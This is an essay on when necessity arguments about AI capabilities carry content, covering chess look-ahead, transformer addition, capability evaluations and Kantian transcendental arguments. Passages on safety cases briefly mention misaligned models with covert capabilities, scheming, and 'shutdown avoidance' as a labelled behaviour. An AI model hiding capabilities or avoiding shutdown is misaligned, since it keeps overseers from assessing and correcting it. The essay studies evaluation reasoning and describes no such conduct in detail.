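# When do necessity arguments about model capabilities carry substantive content?

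## The form of the argument and where it is used

In discussions of artificial intelligence, a necessity argument is an inference from something a system has done to something the system must have in order to do it. An AI agent carries out a long plan, and an observer concludes that the agent must have a model of the world it acts in. Or an AI system behaves well during tests and badly afterwards, and the observer concludes that it must be able to tell a test from real use. Philosophers were drawing inferences of this shape about human minds long before there were computers to draw them about. Some of these arguments give information about the system. Others repeat what the system did in grander words, and it can be surprisingly hard to tell which is which, because they all look like this:

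1. The system achieved outcome O.
2. Anything that achieves O must have capacity C.
3. So the system has C.

The outcome is what the system does or brings about, and a fair description of it leaves out how the system does it. "The program won the game" is a fair description, but "the program out-calculated its opponent" is not, because it already contains the conclusion. The capacity is the ability, internal state or process that the argument attributes to the system. Line 2 is the necessity claim.

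The inference is valid, so line 3 is true if lines 1 and 2 are. In logical notation, line 2 gives ∀x (O(x) → C(x)), line 1 gives O(s) for the system s, and C(s) follows. People sometimes dispute line 1 (perhaps a human was helping, or somebody misreported the score), but that is an ordinary question about what happened. Once everyone agrees on what the system did, any remaining disagreement has to be about line 2. The word "must" in that line is stronger than validity requires, since the inference works even if everything that achieves O merely happens to have C. "Must" adds that no exception could occur, and people mean quite different things by "could".

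### Two claims about a chess program

Here are two necessity claims that somebody might make about the same program:

- A program that wins at chess must be able to win at chess.
- A program that wins at chess must look several moves ahead.

If line 2 is "must be able to win", the argument holds for every possible winning program, but the reader learns nothing beyond line 1. This is a trivial claim, true only because the definition of the capacity contains the outcome. (A claim can also be trivial because it defines the capacity so weakly that every system has it.) "Must look several moves ahead" is a substantive claim. It could have been false, and if it is true, the program takes account, somewhere in its operation, of positions that have not yet arisen on the board. In practice, trivial claims are rarely as obvious as "must be able to win", and identifying them takes some testing.

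A program might win at chess without looking ahead by playing from heuristics, rules of thumb that apply to the current position, although people once assumed that chess required much more than look-ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A program might learn to play forks purely from how they look on the board, without considering any reply. This would be a shortcut, a way of producing an outcome without the capacity it was supposed to require.

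There is good evidence that one version of the look-ahead claim, "a program that wins at chess must run an explicit search while it plays", is false. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports training transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, on 10 million chess games in which the Stockfish engine had valued the legal moves. The largest networks, with up to 270 million parameters, learned to estimate the value of each move in positions that were not in their training data. They performed no explicit search, meaning that no part of the program tried out moves and replies before choosing. The resulting player reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. One such player is enough to refute the claim, because line 2 is about *anything* that achieves the outcome.

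The claim as originally worded could still be true, because a network with no search program attached might do something like looking ahead within its own computation. So "look several moves ahead" covers at least two capacities, and the 2895 rating is evidence only against the need for an attached search program. A defender could loosen the phrase further, until looking ahead meant only picking moves that turn out well later. Every winning program does that, so the claim would then be trivial.

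### Behaviour, internal states and interpretability

A neural network's behaviour is the outputs it gives for its inputs. A chess network, for example, takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. Its internal states are the intermediate numbers, called activations, that it computes layer by layer. Two networks could give the highest probability to the same move in every position but have quite different activations, so even a long record of games may not be enough to determine which process produced them. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) make the general point that behavioural evidence under-determines the explanation of a model's output, and that a purely behavioural test cannot separate two capabilities that always produce the same outputs.

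Interpretability is the attempt to work out what information a network's activations carry and how the network uses it. Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a search program. Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which still has a Lichess rating above 2600. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that had a single winning first move and that this network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. They then overwrote the activations on one square of the board with activations from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less probable the right first move became. Overwriting the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect, in one layer enough on average to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the squares with no special role in it would on average lower 50%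 only to about 37%. A small separate model, trained to read the network's activations, could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

So this network does look ahead, at least in those puzzles. Jenner and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it does so in every position, and the follow-up study *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* found that the behaviour varies a lot with the position, reaching up to seven moves ahead. These experiments support line 3 for one network and a selected set of hard positions, but they do not support line 2. Some other network might play just as well using heuristics alone. As with any necessity claim, one such exception would refute line 2, and finding more networks that look ahead would not rule it out.

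A necessity claim also doesn't guarantee that a system with the capacity will reach the outcome. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted Leela's activations after each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were present, much as they are in the puzzles that Leela solves, but the late layers were biased towards safe play and overrode the answer. When the researchers steered the network against that bias, it played the right move in 71.7% of the cases. Judging Leela by its moves alone would therefore have underestimated its capacity on these puzzles.

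The method is still new. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the internal computation of such networks as largely opaque, and a chess network is far smaller than a commercial language model.

### Explaining, predicting and ruling out

Necessity arguments are most often used to explain a success that someone has already observed. For example, Leela found a sacrifice whose benefit comes two moves later, so it must have considered the opponent's reply.

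A necessity claim also covers systems that nobody has built yet, which makes it useful for prediction. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if a goal-pursuing agent stays within a fixed bound of the best possible performance across a wide enough range of simple tasks, it must have learned a model of its environment, meaning that it can predict the environment accurately. If the proof applies to real agents, a company that expects to build one this general can expect it to contain such a model, even if the training method makes no explicit use of one. How informative that prediction is depends on what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term is ambiguous, and that one can view even a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, as implicitly containing a model of the world.

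The argument can also be used to rule things out. If everything that achieves O has C, then a system without C does not achieve O. This step is called contraposition, and it is as valid as the original argument. For example, one could argue that breaking into a well-protected computer network requires finding an unknown flaw in its software, that a particular AI system cannot find such flaws, and that it therefore cannot break in. This argument is valid, but its conclusion is false if the system can obtain a stolen password.

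A bad necessity claim probably does the most harm in this last use, because someone who wrongly rules out a break-in may connect the system to the internet, while someone who wrongly explains a chess victory only misunderstands a chess program. A trivial claim is no safer to rely on. The argument becomes "the system cannot break in, because it lacks the ability to break in", and one would have to know the conclusion already to establish the premise.

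### Capability evaluations and threat models

Using the argument backwards requires showing that a system lacks a capacity, usually through a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do. As Harding and Sharadin describe it, the evaluator chooses queries (for addition, pairs of numbers) and a success condition (the output equals the sum), and fixes background conditions such as the wording of the prompt.

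Passing a test does not settle whether a system has the capacity being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but nobody would credit it with addition. Their remedy is to vary the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24, and stay the same when the question is reworded with the same numbers. Failing a test does not settle the matter either, because a different prompt or a different way of sampling the output can raise a model's score considerably without any change to the model. Evaluators call the effort to get a system's best performance "elicitation", and a test with weak elicitation may miss a capacity that the system has.

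In safety work, evaluators usually decide which capacities to test for by using a threat model, a step-by-step description of how an AI system could come to cause a particular harm. They ask what the system would need to carry out those steps, and the answer is a necessity claim. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and defines its "critical capability levels" as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to do so. It treats a model that reaches none of these levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the capabilities the harmful scenarios require. The definition states line 2 of the argument, and the judgment of acceptable risk relies on its contrapositive.

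More detailed versions of the argument add a step. In the pattern that *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists strategies for causing unacceptable harm and then designs "proxy tasks". The intent is that a system that fails these tasks could not carry out the strategies. The designer of a proxy task is therefore making a further necessity claim, and the safety argument is only as good as that claim. It also depends on the red team having thought of the strategies that matter.

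### What developers and regulators do with the claims

AI safety has so far relied heavily on arguments of this kind. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that when developers argued that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm, they relied primarily on the systems' lack of capability. Newer documents make more complex arguments but still rely on claims about what a model lacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that the covert capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes.

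EU regulators have asked for the same kind of reasoning. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, commits signatories to identifying a model's systemic risks around decisions such as a release or a large training run. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that four categories get particular attention, among them loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities. A category like "loss of control" describes an outcome, so before anyone can test for it, someone has to say what a system would need to cause it. If they get this wrong, the developer may test carefully for something the harm does not depend on.

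Decisions based on these arguments can disrupt a developer's work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at that level can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, but being unable to rule it out was enough for the company to pause all work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold.

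## When the claim only restates the behaviour

A necessity claim gives a developer no information about the system in three common cases. The definition of the capacity may include the outcome, or it may be so weak that every system has the capacity. Someone may also prove the claim in a weak sense and then use it in a strong one.

### The dormitive virtue

The standard example of putting the outcome into the definition comes from Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*. Doctors ask a medical student why opium makes people sleep, and he replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. His reply relies on the necessity claim that anything that reliably makes people sleep must have a dormitive virtue. The claim is true because "dormitive virtue" means a power to make people sleep.

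Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* sorts philosophers' complaints about this answer. If the virtue is just the fact that people who take opium fall asleep, the answer is circular. If it is something else inside the opium, the answer is mysterious, because the student's only evidence for it is the sleeping. Either way, he has left out how opium works. John Locke had the same worry about the word "faculty" in 1689. He argued that saying the body has a digestive faculty only means that whatever digests is able to digest.

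Taylor also notes, in the student's favour, that his answer directs attention to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. Similarly, saying that a model broke into a server because it has "hacking capability" at least locates the cause in the model rather than in a human who was helping it. But this is not new information to anyone who had already agreed that the model broke in by itself.

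Some AI researchers deliberately define their terms by behaviour alone. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol", and treats terms like "shutdown avoidance" as labels for clusters of outputs under a scoring rule. It explicitly does not infer intent or drives from them. Under these definitions, "a model that produced these outputs must have shutdown avoidance" is trivially true, and harmless as long as nobody treats it as an explanation.

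Restating the behaviour can also make a system sound less capable than it is. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner call the idea that one can settle what a language model can do by pointing out that it predicts the next word, or multiplies matrices, the "Re-description Fallacy". Both descriptions are accurate, but neither identifies the mechanism that produces a particular answer.

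### Capacities that everything has

Suppose someone claims that a system that answers questions about a text must represent the text. Whether this claim is about the system's internal states depends on what "represent" means. On one weak definition, a system represents a text if a good enough decoding method could recover the text from the system's state. Millière and Buckner give an example of how little this requires. If you throw block letters spelling a word into a pond, someone with the right apparatus might be able to recover the word from the ripples. The pond would then represent the word, and so would almost anything else the letters disturbed.

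This definition isn't circular, since it doesn't mention answering questions, but it doesn't distinguish the language model from the pond. A more useful claim would be that the model *uses* the information when it answers, which the pond doesn't do. That claim needs different evidence, because decoding a word from a network's activations shows that the information is there but not that the network uses it.

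### Proving one thing and using another

Words like "want" and "believe" have both weak and strong senses, so it is easy to switch between them by accident. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses theories of belief and desire in order of how much internal structure they require. For a dispositionalist, to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. A "narrow" version of this view leaves out dispositions to have conscious experiences, and a "wide" version includes them. Representationalist theories require more internal structure.

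Suppose an AI agent is asked to book a flight. It tries a second airline when the first is full, and keeps going until it has a ticket. On a narrow dispositionalist theory, it is easy to argue that the agent wants to book the flight. But a disposition to try another airline doesn't imply that the agent would be frustrated if a user cancelled the task, or that it would resist. Whether long tasks require wanting in some stronger sense is a separate dispute. *AI Wellbeing* avoids switching between senses of "want" by considering each theory separately, and concludes that almost all of them suggest that language agents and related systems can have beliefs and desires.

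This mistake can be harder to spot than a dormitive virtue, because the proof may be sound and the conclusion interesting even though they are about different things.

### What it takes for a model to have a capability

The word "capability" has the same problem. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that treating a benchmark score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is. Harding and Sharadin offer such a theory, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites it for its own definition.

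A model that has done something can do it, in the trivial sense that it just did. Harding and Sharadin set that sense aside because it isn't what evaluators are interested in. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. It could answer any question correctly by luck, and nobody would learn much from that. So a capability in the sense that interests evaluators requires reliable success.

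Reliability isn't enough either. Their other example is Kevin, who correctly sorts a collection of vases into genuine Ming and forgeries only because he has seen them before and memorised the labels. To exclude cases like his, they add a condition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The fuller definition requires some set of background conditions (the prompt, for example) in which the following holds reliably across the test questions: if the model's output is best explained as directed at the task, it succeeds. "Trying" here involves no will or feeling. An evaluator can check for it by varying the question, as in the 23 + 34 example.

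In practice, the evaluator discards outputs that were not attempts, counts the successes among the rest, and repeats this under different conditions. A model counts as having the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. This gives sensible results for models trained to refuse harmful requests. Such training usually makes a model try less often but leaves it just as likely to succeed when it does try, so the model keeps the capability.

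On this account, a necessity claim can be true by definition or false, depending on how we describe the outcome. Suppose the outcome is that a model reliably gives correct sums under some prompt, and that the best explanation of its outputs is that they are directed at adding. Then "anything that achieves this must be able to add" needs no investigation, because the outcome already meets every condition in the definition of being able to add. If the outcome is only that the model once answered "57" to 23 + 34, the same claim is false, and UNIFORM is a counterexample.

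I don't think this counts against the account, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write working malware may not care how the model does it. But it does limit what the evaluator can conclude. Harding and Sharadin accept that if a rule of thumb gave Kevin the right answer for every vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries, whatever the rule was.

 A necessity claim that uses "capability" in this sense therefore can't reveal the method.

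The word "capability" can carry more content. Harding and Sharadin allow success conditions that apply to a model's internal states, so that having a capability can require representing some property of the input or doing a particular computation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats capabilities as latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that evaluators infer from scores and use to predict performance on new tasks. In either sense, the claim that a model must have the capability could turn out to be wrong.

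### Four tests

Before relying on a necessity claim, it is worth checking four things:

1. One can describe the capacity without mentioning the outcome.
2. Some possible system lacks the capacity.
3. The capacity predicts something beyond the outcome.
4. The capacity keeps one meaning from the premise to the conclusion.

For the first test, it helps to replace technical terms with their definitions. "Dormitive virtue" doesn't contain the word "sleep", but its definition does. The second test is about any system at all, including ones that fail at the task. (If the claim is true, every system that succeeds has the capacity, so looking only at successful systems would make every true claim appear trivial.)

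The third test, which requires a prediction, is probably the most useful in practice. The prediction might be an error on a particular kind of input, success at a related task, or a change in behaviour when someone alters an internal state. If nobody can think of one, the claim probably only restates the behaviour. A claim that passes all four tests can still be false, since the tests only check whether there is something to be right or wrong about.

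### Adding two ten-digit numbers

Addition is a good case to try them on, because everyone agrees on what the right answers are. Let the outcome be that a system gives the correct sum for every pair of ten-digit numbers, with zeros in front of shorter numbers, so that 1 is 0000000001. Here are four claims about such a system:

- It must be able to add.
- It must pass carries from the lowest digit to the highest.
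- It must use the school method.
- It must understand number.

"Able to add" is another dormitive virtue. Here it means giving correct sums, and it predicts nothing except more correct sums.

The claim about carries is substantive, and it has a short proof. The questions 9999999999 + 0 and 9999999999 + 1 differ only in their last digit, but the first answer starts with 9 and the second with 1. A system that gets both right must therefore change the leading digit of its answer when the last digit of the question changes. It can only do that if information about the last digit reaches whatever produces the leading digit. This applies to a person with a pencil as well as to a neural network.

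The capacity is that a change in the lowest column can affect the top digit when every column in between sums to nine. This description doesn't mention correct answers, and a system could have the capacity and still get every sum wrong, for instance by always writing the wrong last digit. The claim also predicts where systems without the capacity will fail. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition. They found that it worked out each middle digit of the answer from three columns, the digit's own and the two to its right. A carry from further away could not affect the digit, so their analysis predicted that the network would struggle with sums like 445 + 555, where the carry has to cross two columns that sum to nine. It did struggle with those sums, although it could do 45 + 55.

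The proof shows only that the lowest digit must be able to influence the highest. A giant table listing the answers to all 10²⁰ questions would also give a different leading digit when the last digit changed, without ever computing a one and passing it on. The claim that the system has an internal state standing for "carry the one" uses "carry" in a stronger sense, and testing it would require looking inside the system.

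"Uses the school method" passes all four tests and is false. The school method starts with the rightmost column and works left. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, describe an exact method that can start from the left. It gives each column one of three labels:

- 0 if the digits sum to 8 or less, so the column cannot produce a carry
- 1 if they sum to 10 or more, so it must
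- U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9, so it produces a carry only if it receives one

The last column receives no carry, so a sum of 9 there is labelled 0. To find the carry into a digit, the method moves right from that digit, skipping columns labelled U, and takes the first 0 or 1 it reaches. For 555 + 448, the labels are U, U and 1, so the carry into the leading digit is 1, which matches the correct answer, 1003.

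This method refutes the claim even if no network uses it. But Quirke and colleagues also trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. Of those 29, 27 could add, and the researchers found the components that the method requires in all 27. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found other small transformers that do something closer to what children learn, adding the digits in each position and then carrying a one where necessary. *Combinatorics of balanced carries* (2013) studies a stranger method, in which digits can be negative and a column can carry 1, 0 or −1.

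The claim that a system must understand number to give correct sums can't be judged until "understands number" is defined. If it means giving correct sums, the claim is trivial. If it also means knowing which of two numbers is larger, or how to count a pile of apples, the claim is false, because a simple adding circuit gives correct sums and does neither. If it means some kind of conscious grasp, correct sums provide very little evidence about it. People who disagree over whether a calculator understands number may agree about everything the calculator does.

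### How high the bar is

The proof about carries assumed that the system gets every sum right. Real tests usually require less than perfect accuracy, which changes what a system needs to pass them.

A system might determine whether a digit receives a carry from only the three columns to its right. If the digits in each of those columns sum to nine, the carry depends on columns further right, and the system treats it as zero. Two random digits sum to nine with probability 0.1, and a carry arrives from further right about half the time, so the chance of an error at a given digit is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005. Only the top seven of the eleven possible answer digits have more than three columns to their right, so the chance of any error is at most about 7 × 0.0005 = 0.0035. The system is therefore right on at least 99.65% of random sums.

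The exact figure is slightly higher, at about 99.69%. One reason is that the chance of a carry is a little under a half. Diaconis and Fulman (2008), in *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix*, give a formula that puts it at ½(1 − 10⁻ʲ) for the *j*th column from the right, which is 0.45 for the first column and 0.495 for the second. The other reason is that a long run of nines can spoil several digits of the same answer, which still makes only one wrong sum. The same calculation for other systems of this kind gives:

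| Columns the system looks back | Random ten-digit sums it gets right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 64.9% |
| 2 | 96.4% |
| 3 | 99.69% |
| 6 | 99.9998% |
| 9 | all but about one in 2.2 billion |
| 10 | all |

So a system needs full carrying for perfect addition but not for 99% accuracy. The three-column system would get a perfect score on a test of 100 random sums about 73% of the time. Even on a million random sums, the six-column system would make only about two errors. Asking for 9999999999 + 1 would be a much better test of whether a system passes carries all the way.

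This happens with real networks too. According to Quirke and colleagues, the earlier one-layer network reached 99% accuracy despite failing on long carries. Adding more of the hard sums to the training data helped a one-layer network train faster but didn't fix the problem. Adding a second layer, with three attention heads (the parts that move information between positions), greatly reduced the errors.

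Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found a similar pattern in two language models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which seem to look only one column ahead when adding three-digit numbers. They calculated that this shortcut would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But the calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely, when nine is the most common total for two random digits. Allowing for that lowers the prediction to 95%, so the match is less close than it appears. The better evidence is that the models did badly on specially chosen sums whose middle column added up to nine, and well on the others.

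### Why a theorem can be informative

The claim about carries follows from the definition of addition, so in a sense it could never have been false, but that does not make it trivial. If it did, all of mathematics would be trivial, yet mathematical results can surprise mathematicians.

Diaconis and Fulman were surprised by a connection between carries in addition and card shuffling. When you add a list of random numbers, the amounts carried from each column to the next form a sequence. You get a second sequence by repeatedly shuffling a deck with one card for each number on the list and counting, after each shuffle, the places where a card is followed by a lower one. They proved that the two sequences follow exactly the same probabilities if each shuffle divides the deck into as many piles as the number base, which is ten for decimal numbers. They report that when they noticed the similarities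 they hollered, "Wait, this is all about shuffling cards!" The result follows from the definitions of adding and shuffling, but nobody would find it just by reading those definitions.

"Able to add" is trivial as a requirement for producing correct sums because it is defined as producing them. The definition of a correct sum doesn't specify which digits of the question can affect which digits of the answer, and someone could add correctly for years without thinking about this. Saying that a claim about which digits affect which could have been false means that someone could reasonably have doubted it before seeing the proof.

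People can also be wrong about what follows from a definition. Quirke and Barez set out a framework for what any algorithm must do to add correctly, and wrote that a long carry requires working from the lower digits to the higher ones. The left-to-right method later showed that this was false, though it seems just as obvious as the claim that the lowest digit must be able to affect the highest.

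## Transcendental arguments in philosophy

The proof about carries works because addition has an exact definition. Philosophers have often tried to prove necessity claims about thought and experience, which lack exact definitions, mostly through transcendental arguments. A transcendental argument starts from a fact about our minds that nobody seriously denies, such as the fact that we have experiences. It concludes that some further condition must hold, because the fact would be impossible without it. The standard examples are Immanuel Kant's, from the 1780s.

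Transcendental arguments are usually aimed at a sceptic who doubts that we can know, for example, that there are physical objects or other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* explains that such an argument therefore has to start from something the sceptic already accepts and rely on a necessity stronger than causal necessity. Light is causally necessary for sight, but people learned this by observation, which the sceptic doesn't trust. So the argument needs a necessity claim that is a priori, meaning knowable without observation, but still has consequences for what exists outside the mind.

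### Kant and Strawson

Kant added his "Refutation of Idealism" to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1787. He was answering Descartes, who accepted that he had thoughts and sensations but treated the existence of objects in space as open to doubt. In outline, Kant argues as follows:

1. You are aware that your mental states come in an order, for example that you felt pleasure before the pain you feel now.
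2. To be aware of that order, you must be aware of something that has lasted from the earlier state until now.
3. The lasting thing can't be your self, because looking inward never reveals a permanent self. It can't be your impressions either, because they don't last.
4. So it is an object outside you.
5. So you can't have invented outside objects on the basis of your impressions, since you needed the objects to put the impressions in order. Your awareness of them comes from experience that is generally accurate.

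Step 2 contains the necessity claim. The outcome is knowing which of your mental states came first, and the capacity is awareness of something that lasts. Step 3 rules out anything inside the mind as the lasting thing, and Kant needs it because step 2 alone would allow the lasting thing to be you. If Kant is right, Descartes could not have had the inner experience he was sure of without the outer experience he doubted.

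P. F. Strawson, in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), wanted to keep the core of this argument without Kant's theory of how the mind works. His "objectivity argument" starts from self-consciousness:

1. Being self-conscious means being able to ascribe various experiences to yourself, and being aware that they all belong to one subject.
2. To think of experiences as yours, you must be able to think of them as experiences.
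3. To do that, you need a distinction between how things are and how you experience them.
4. Only experience of objects that exist independently of you makes room for that distinction.
5. So there are objects that exist independently of you.

A straight stick that looks bent in water illustrates the distinction in step 3. Steps 2 and 3 are also necessity claims, but they only connect some ways of thinking with others. Step 4 is supposed to take Strawson's argument from how we think to how the world is.

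### The substitution objection

A 1968 article by Barry Stroud changed most philosophers' minds about these arguments. It discusses claims that some statement S must be true for language to be possible. Stroud wrote that the sceptic can "always" reply that it is enough for us to believe S, or for S to look true, whether or not it is true.

The same reply seems to work against Strawson. Someone who has spent their whole life in a well-organised dream could dream of a stick in water and judge that it looks bent but is really straight. They would be distinguishing how things are from how they seem, and they could think of their experiences as experiences, even though there is no stick. The sceptic can reply to Kant that ordering your mental states requires experiences that *seem* to be of lasting objects outside you.

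Donald Davidson argued that a creature could have thoughts only if it shared a world with other thinkers, because their responses to the same things help determine what its thoughts are about. But robots that responded in the right ways might be an adequate substitute for those other thinkers.

Without an extra premise, arguments like Kant's and Strawson's support conclusions only about our beliefs and how things appear to us. A defender could add verificationism, the view that a sentence is meaningful only if we can determine whether it is true, or idealism, in the sense that the world does not differ from how it appears to us. Both views are hard to accept, and Stroud pointed out that they would also make the original argument superfluous. For example, if verificationism is true and "there are physical objects" is meaningful, then we can find out whether there are any, which is enough to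 defeat the sceptic without considering the order of experiences.

At least one transcendental argument shows that its conclusion is true, not just that we must believe it, without relying on verificationism or idealism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* notes that one can read Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" as a transcendental argument, with existing as the necessary condition of thinking. Believing that you exist can't substitute for existing, because you have to exist to believe it.

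### Does the objection apply to every argument?

Stroud later gave a more general reason for his doubts. He accepted that we can discover that thinking in one way requires thinking in another. But getting from facts about our thinking to facts about an independent world would require crossing a "bridge of necessity", and he thought anyone who claimed to have crossed it should explain how.

Stern (2007), in *Transcendental Arguments*, replies that Stroud must himself explain why necessary links within thought should be easier to establish than links between thought and the world. Knowing our own minds better than anything else would not explain this. Someone in pain may know immediately that they are in pain, but nobody can find out by introspection that being self-conscious *requires* distinguishing how things are from how they seem. That is a claim about what is possible, and having the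 thoughts in question doesn't make anyone an authority on it.

Stern doesn't conclude that Kant succeeded. His own objection is that our judgments about what is possible sometimes go wrong, just as perception does, and the sceptic distrusts perception for that reason. If Kant's defender replies that occasional error isn't a good enough reason for doubt, the same reply defends ordinary perception, and we could have answered the sceptic without Kant's argument.

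In *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, Schüz (2023) questions Stroud's use of the word "always". Believing in outside objects doesn't make them exist, but Kant's argument had a further premise. He claimed that we can order our experiences only if there are such objects. Stroud could appeal to the intuition that the belief might still be false, but Kant's defenders have the opposite intuition, which leaves a stalemate. Stroud could also appeal to the world's independence from our minds. Schüz argues that this either assumes what Stroud needs to show or requires him to know something about the world a priori, the kind of knowledge he finds suspect.

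Schüz thinks Stroud's best option is to argue that nobody can ascribe beliefs about the world without treating truth as independent of belief. That is also a transcendental argument, although its conclusion is only about how we must think. According to Schüz, anyone who accepts it must also separate ordinary empirical truths, which the substitution objection does cover, from truths that set our standard for what counts as objective. He compares the standard-setting truths to the metre bar in Paris. When the bar defined the metre, nobody could have measured it and found it to be the wrong length.

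Even if Schüz is right, this offers Kant limited help. Schüz explicitly doesn't present it as an answer to scepticism about the external world. A critic can also drop the word "always" and challenge one argument at a time. A critic of Strawson needs the lifelong dream only to be possible.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Stephan Körner, writing at about the same time as Stroud, raised a different objection. If Kant shows that people can order their experiences by using the concept of a lasting object, he has shown that the concept is sufficient. To show that it is necessary, he would have to rule out every other set of concepts that might also order experience, including some that humans may be unable to imagine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Körner called such arguments hopeless for this reason.

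For example, each memory might carry a mark of its age, like the date on a photograph, and people might work out the order from these marks. Nothing would then have to last from the earlier experience to the later one, and Kant's step 2 would be false. This explanation may not work, since someone would have to explain how a mark comes to mean "earlier". But Kant's argument succeeds only if this and every other alternative fail.

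The argument that a long carry requires working from right to left had the same problem, because it did not rule out another method. But a proof can sometimes rule out every alternative at once. The proof that the lowest digit must be able to affect the highest used two sums and the definition of a correct answer rather than a comparison of methods, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Kant's difficulty is that there is no comparably exact definition of being aware that one experience came before another. Schaper (1974), in *Are transcendental deductions impossible?*, also doubted that Körner had settled the matter, and called it misplaced optimism to think he had spared philosophers the details of Kant's arguments.

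A philosopher who can't go through the alternatives one by one might say that no alternative is conceivable. Mizrahi (2017), in *Transcendental Arguments, Conceivability, and Global vs. Local Skepticism*, argues that transcendental arguments have to rely on this move if the sceptic is to accept their premises, and that the move is unsafe. Someone else might be able to conceive of what I can't, and my failure may only show a lack of imagination.

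The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two possible replies. The first is that the necessity claim might rest on something other than conceivability, such as the essential nature of experience or a contradiction that follows from supposing the condition absent. The second is that one could treat inconceivability as fallible evidence of impossibility. The second reply seems reasonable, but it weakens the argument, because the conclusion is then only as secure as the search for alternatives was thorough. A claim that many people have tried hard and failed to refute is better supported than one that seemed obvious to its author.

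### Ian Waterman

Philosophers have also made claims of this kind about bodily action, and a medical case seemed to refute two of them:

- To guide your actions by what you perceive, you must be aware of where the parts of your body are.
- To experience yourself as intentionally acting on your own body, you must have some kind of awareness that represents that body.

Both claims are plausible. To pick up a cup, you need to know where it is in relation to your hand, which takes more than seeing where the cup is. To scratch your head, you have to locate the itch in relation to the rest of your body and bring a hand to it. People normally do this without looking, because they can feel where their limbs are. The claims grew out of the idea that intentional action requires bodily awareness based on sensation.

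Ian Waterman lost the use of the large sensory nerve fibres below his neck, which left him with almost no sensation there. At first he could barely move without falling, but with training he learned to use sight to walk and do other things again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he could guide his actions by what he saw, without the awareness of bodily position that was supposed to be necessary. He could also experience himself as acting on his own body, although he relied on his eyes rather than on the usual inner representation of it.

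How much this refutes depends on how the claim is worded. Waterman is strong evidence against the claim that action requires *feeling* where your limbs are. A defender could reply that he had lost almost all sensation below the neck rather than all of it, but would then have to explain how the remainder was enough. His case is consistent with the weaker claim that action requires some source of information about where your limbs are, since he used sight. That claim is still substantive, because it predicts that he would have serious trouble acting in the dark.

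The case also raises the question of whether the original claims were a priori. If philosophers could know them by reflection alone, it is strange that a patient could refute them. We don't need to examine sisters to know that they are all siblings. One answer is that actual cases are relevant because a necessary truth holds in every possible situation, including actual ones. But true statements of arithmetic also hold in every possible situation, and no patient could refute them.

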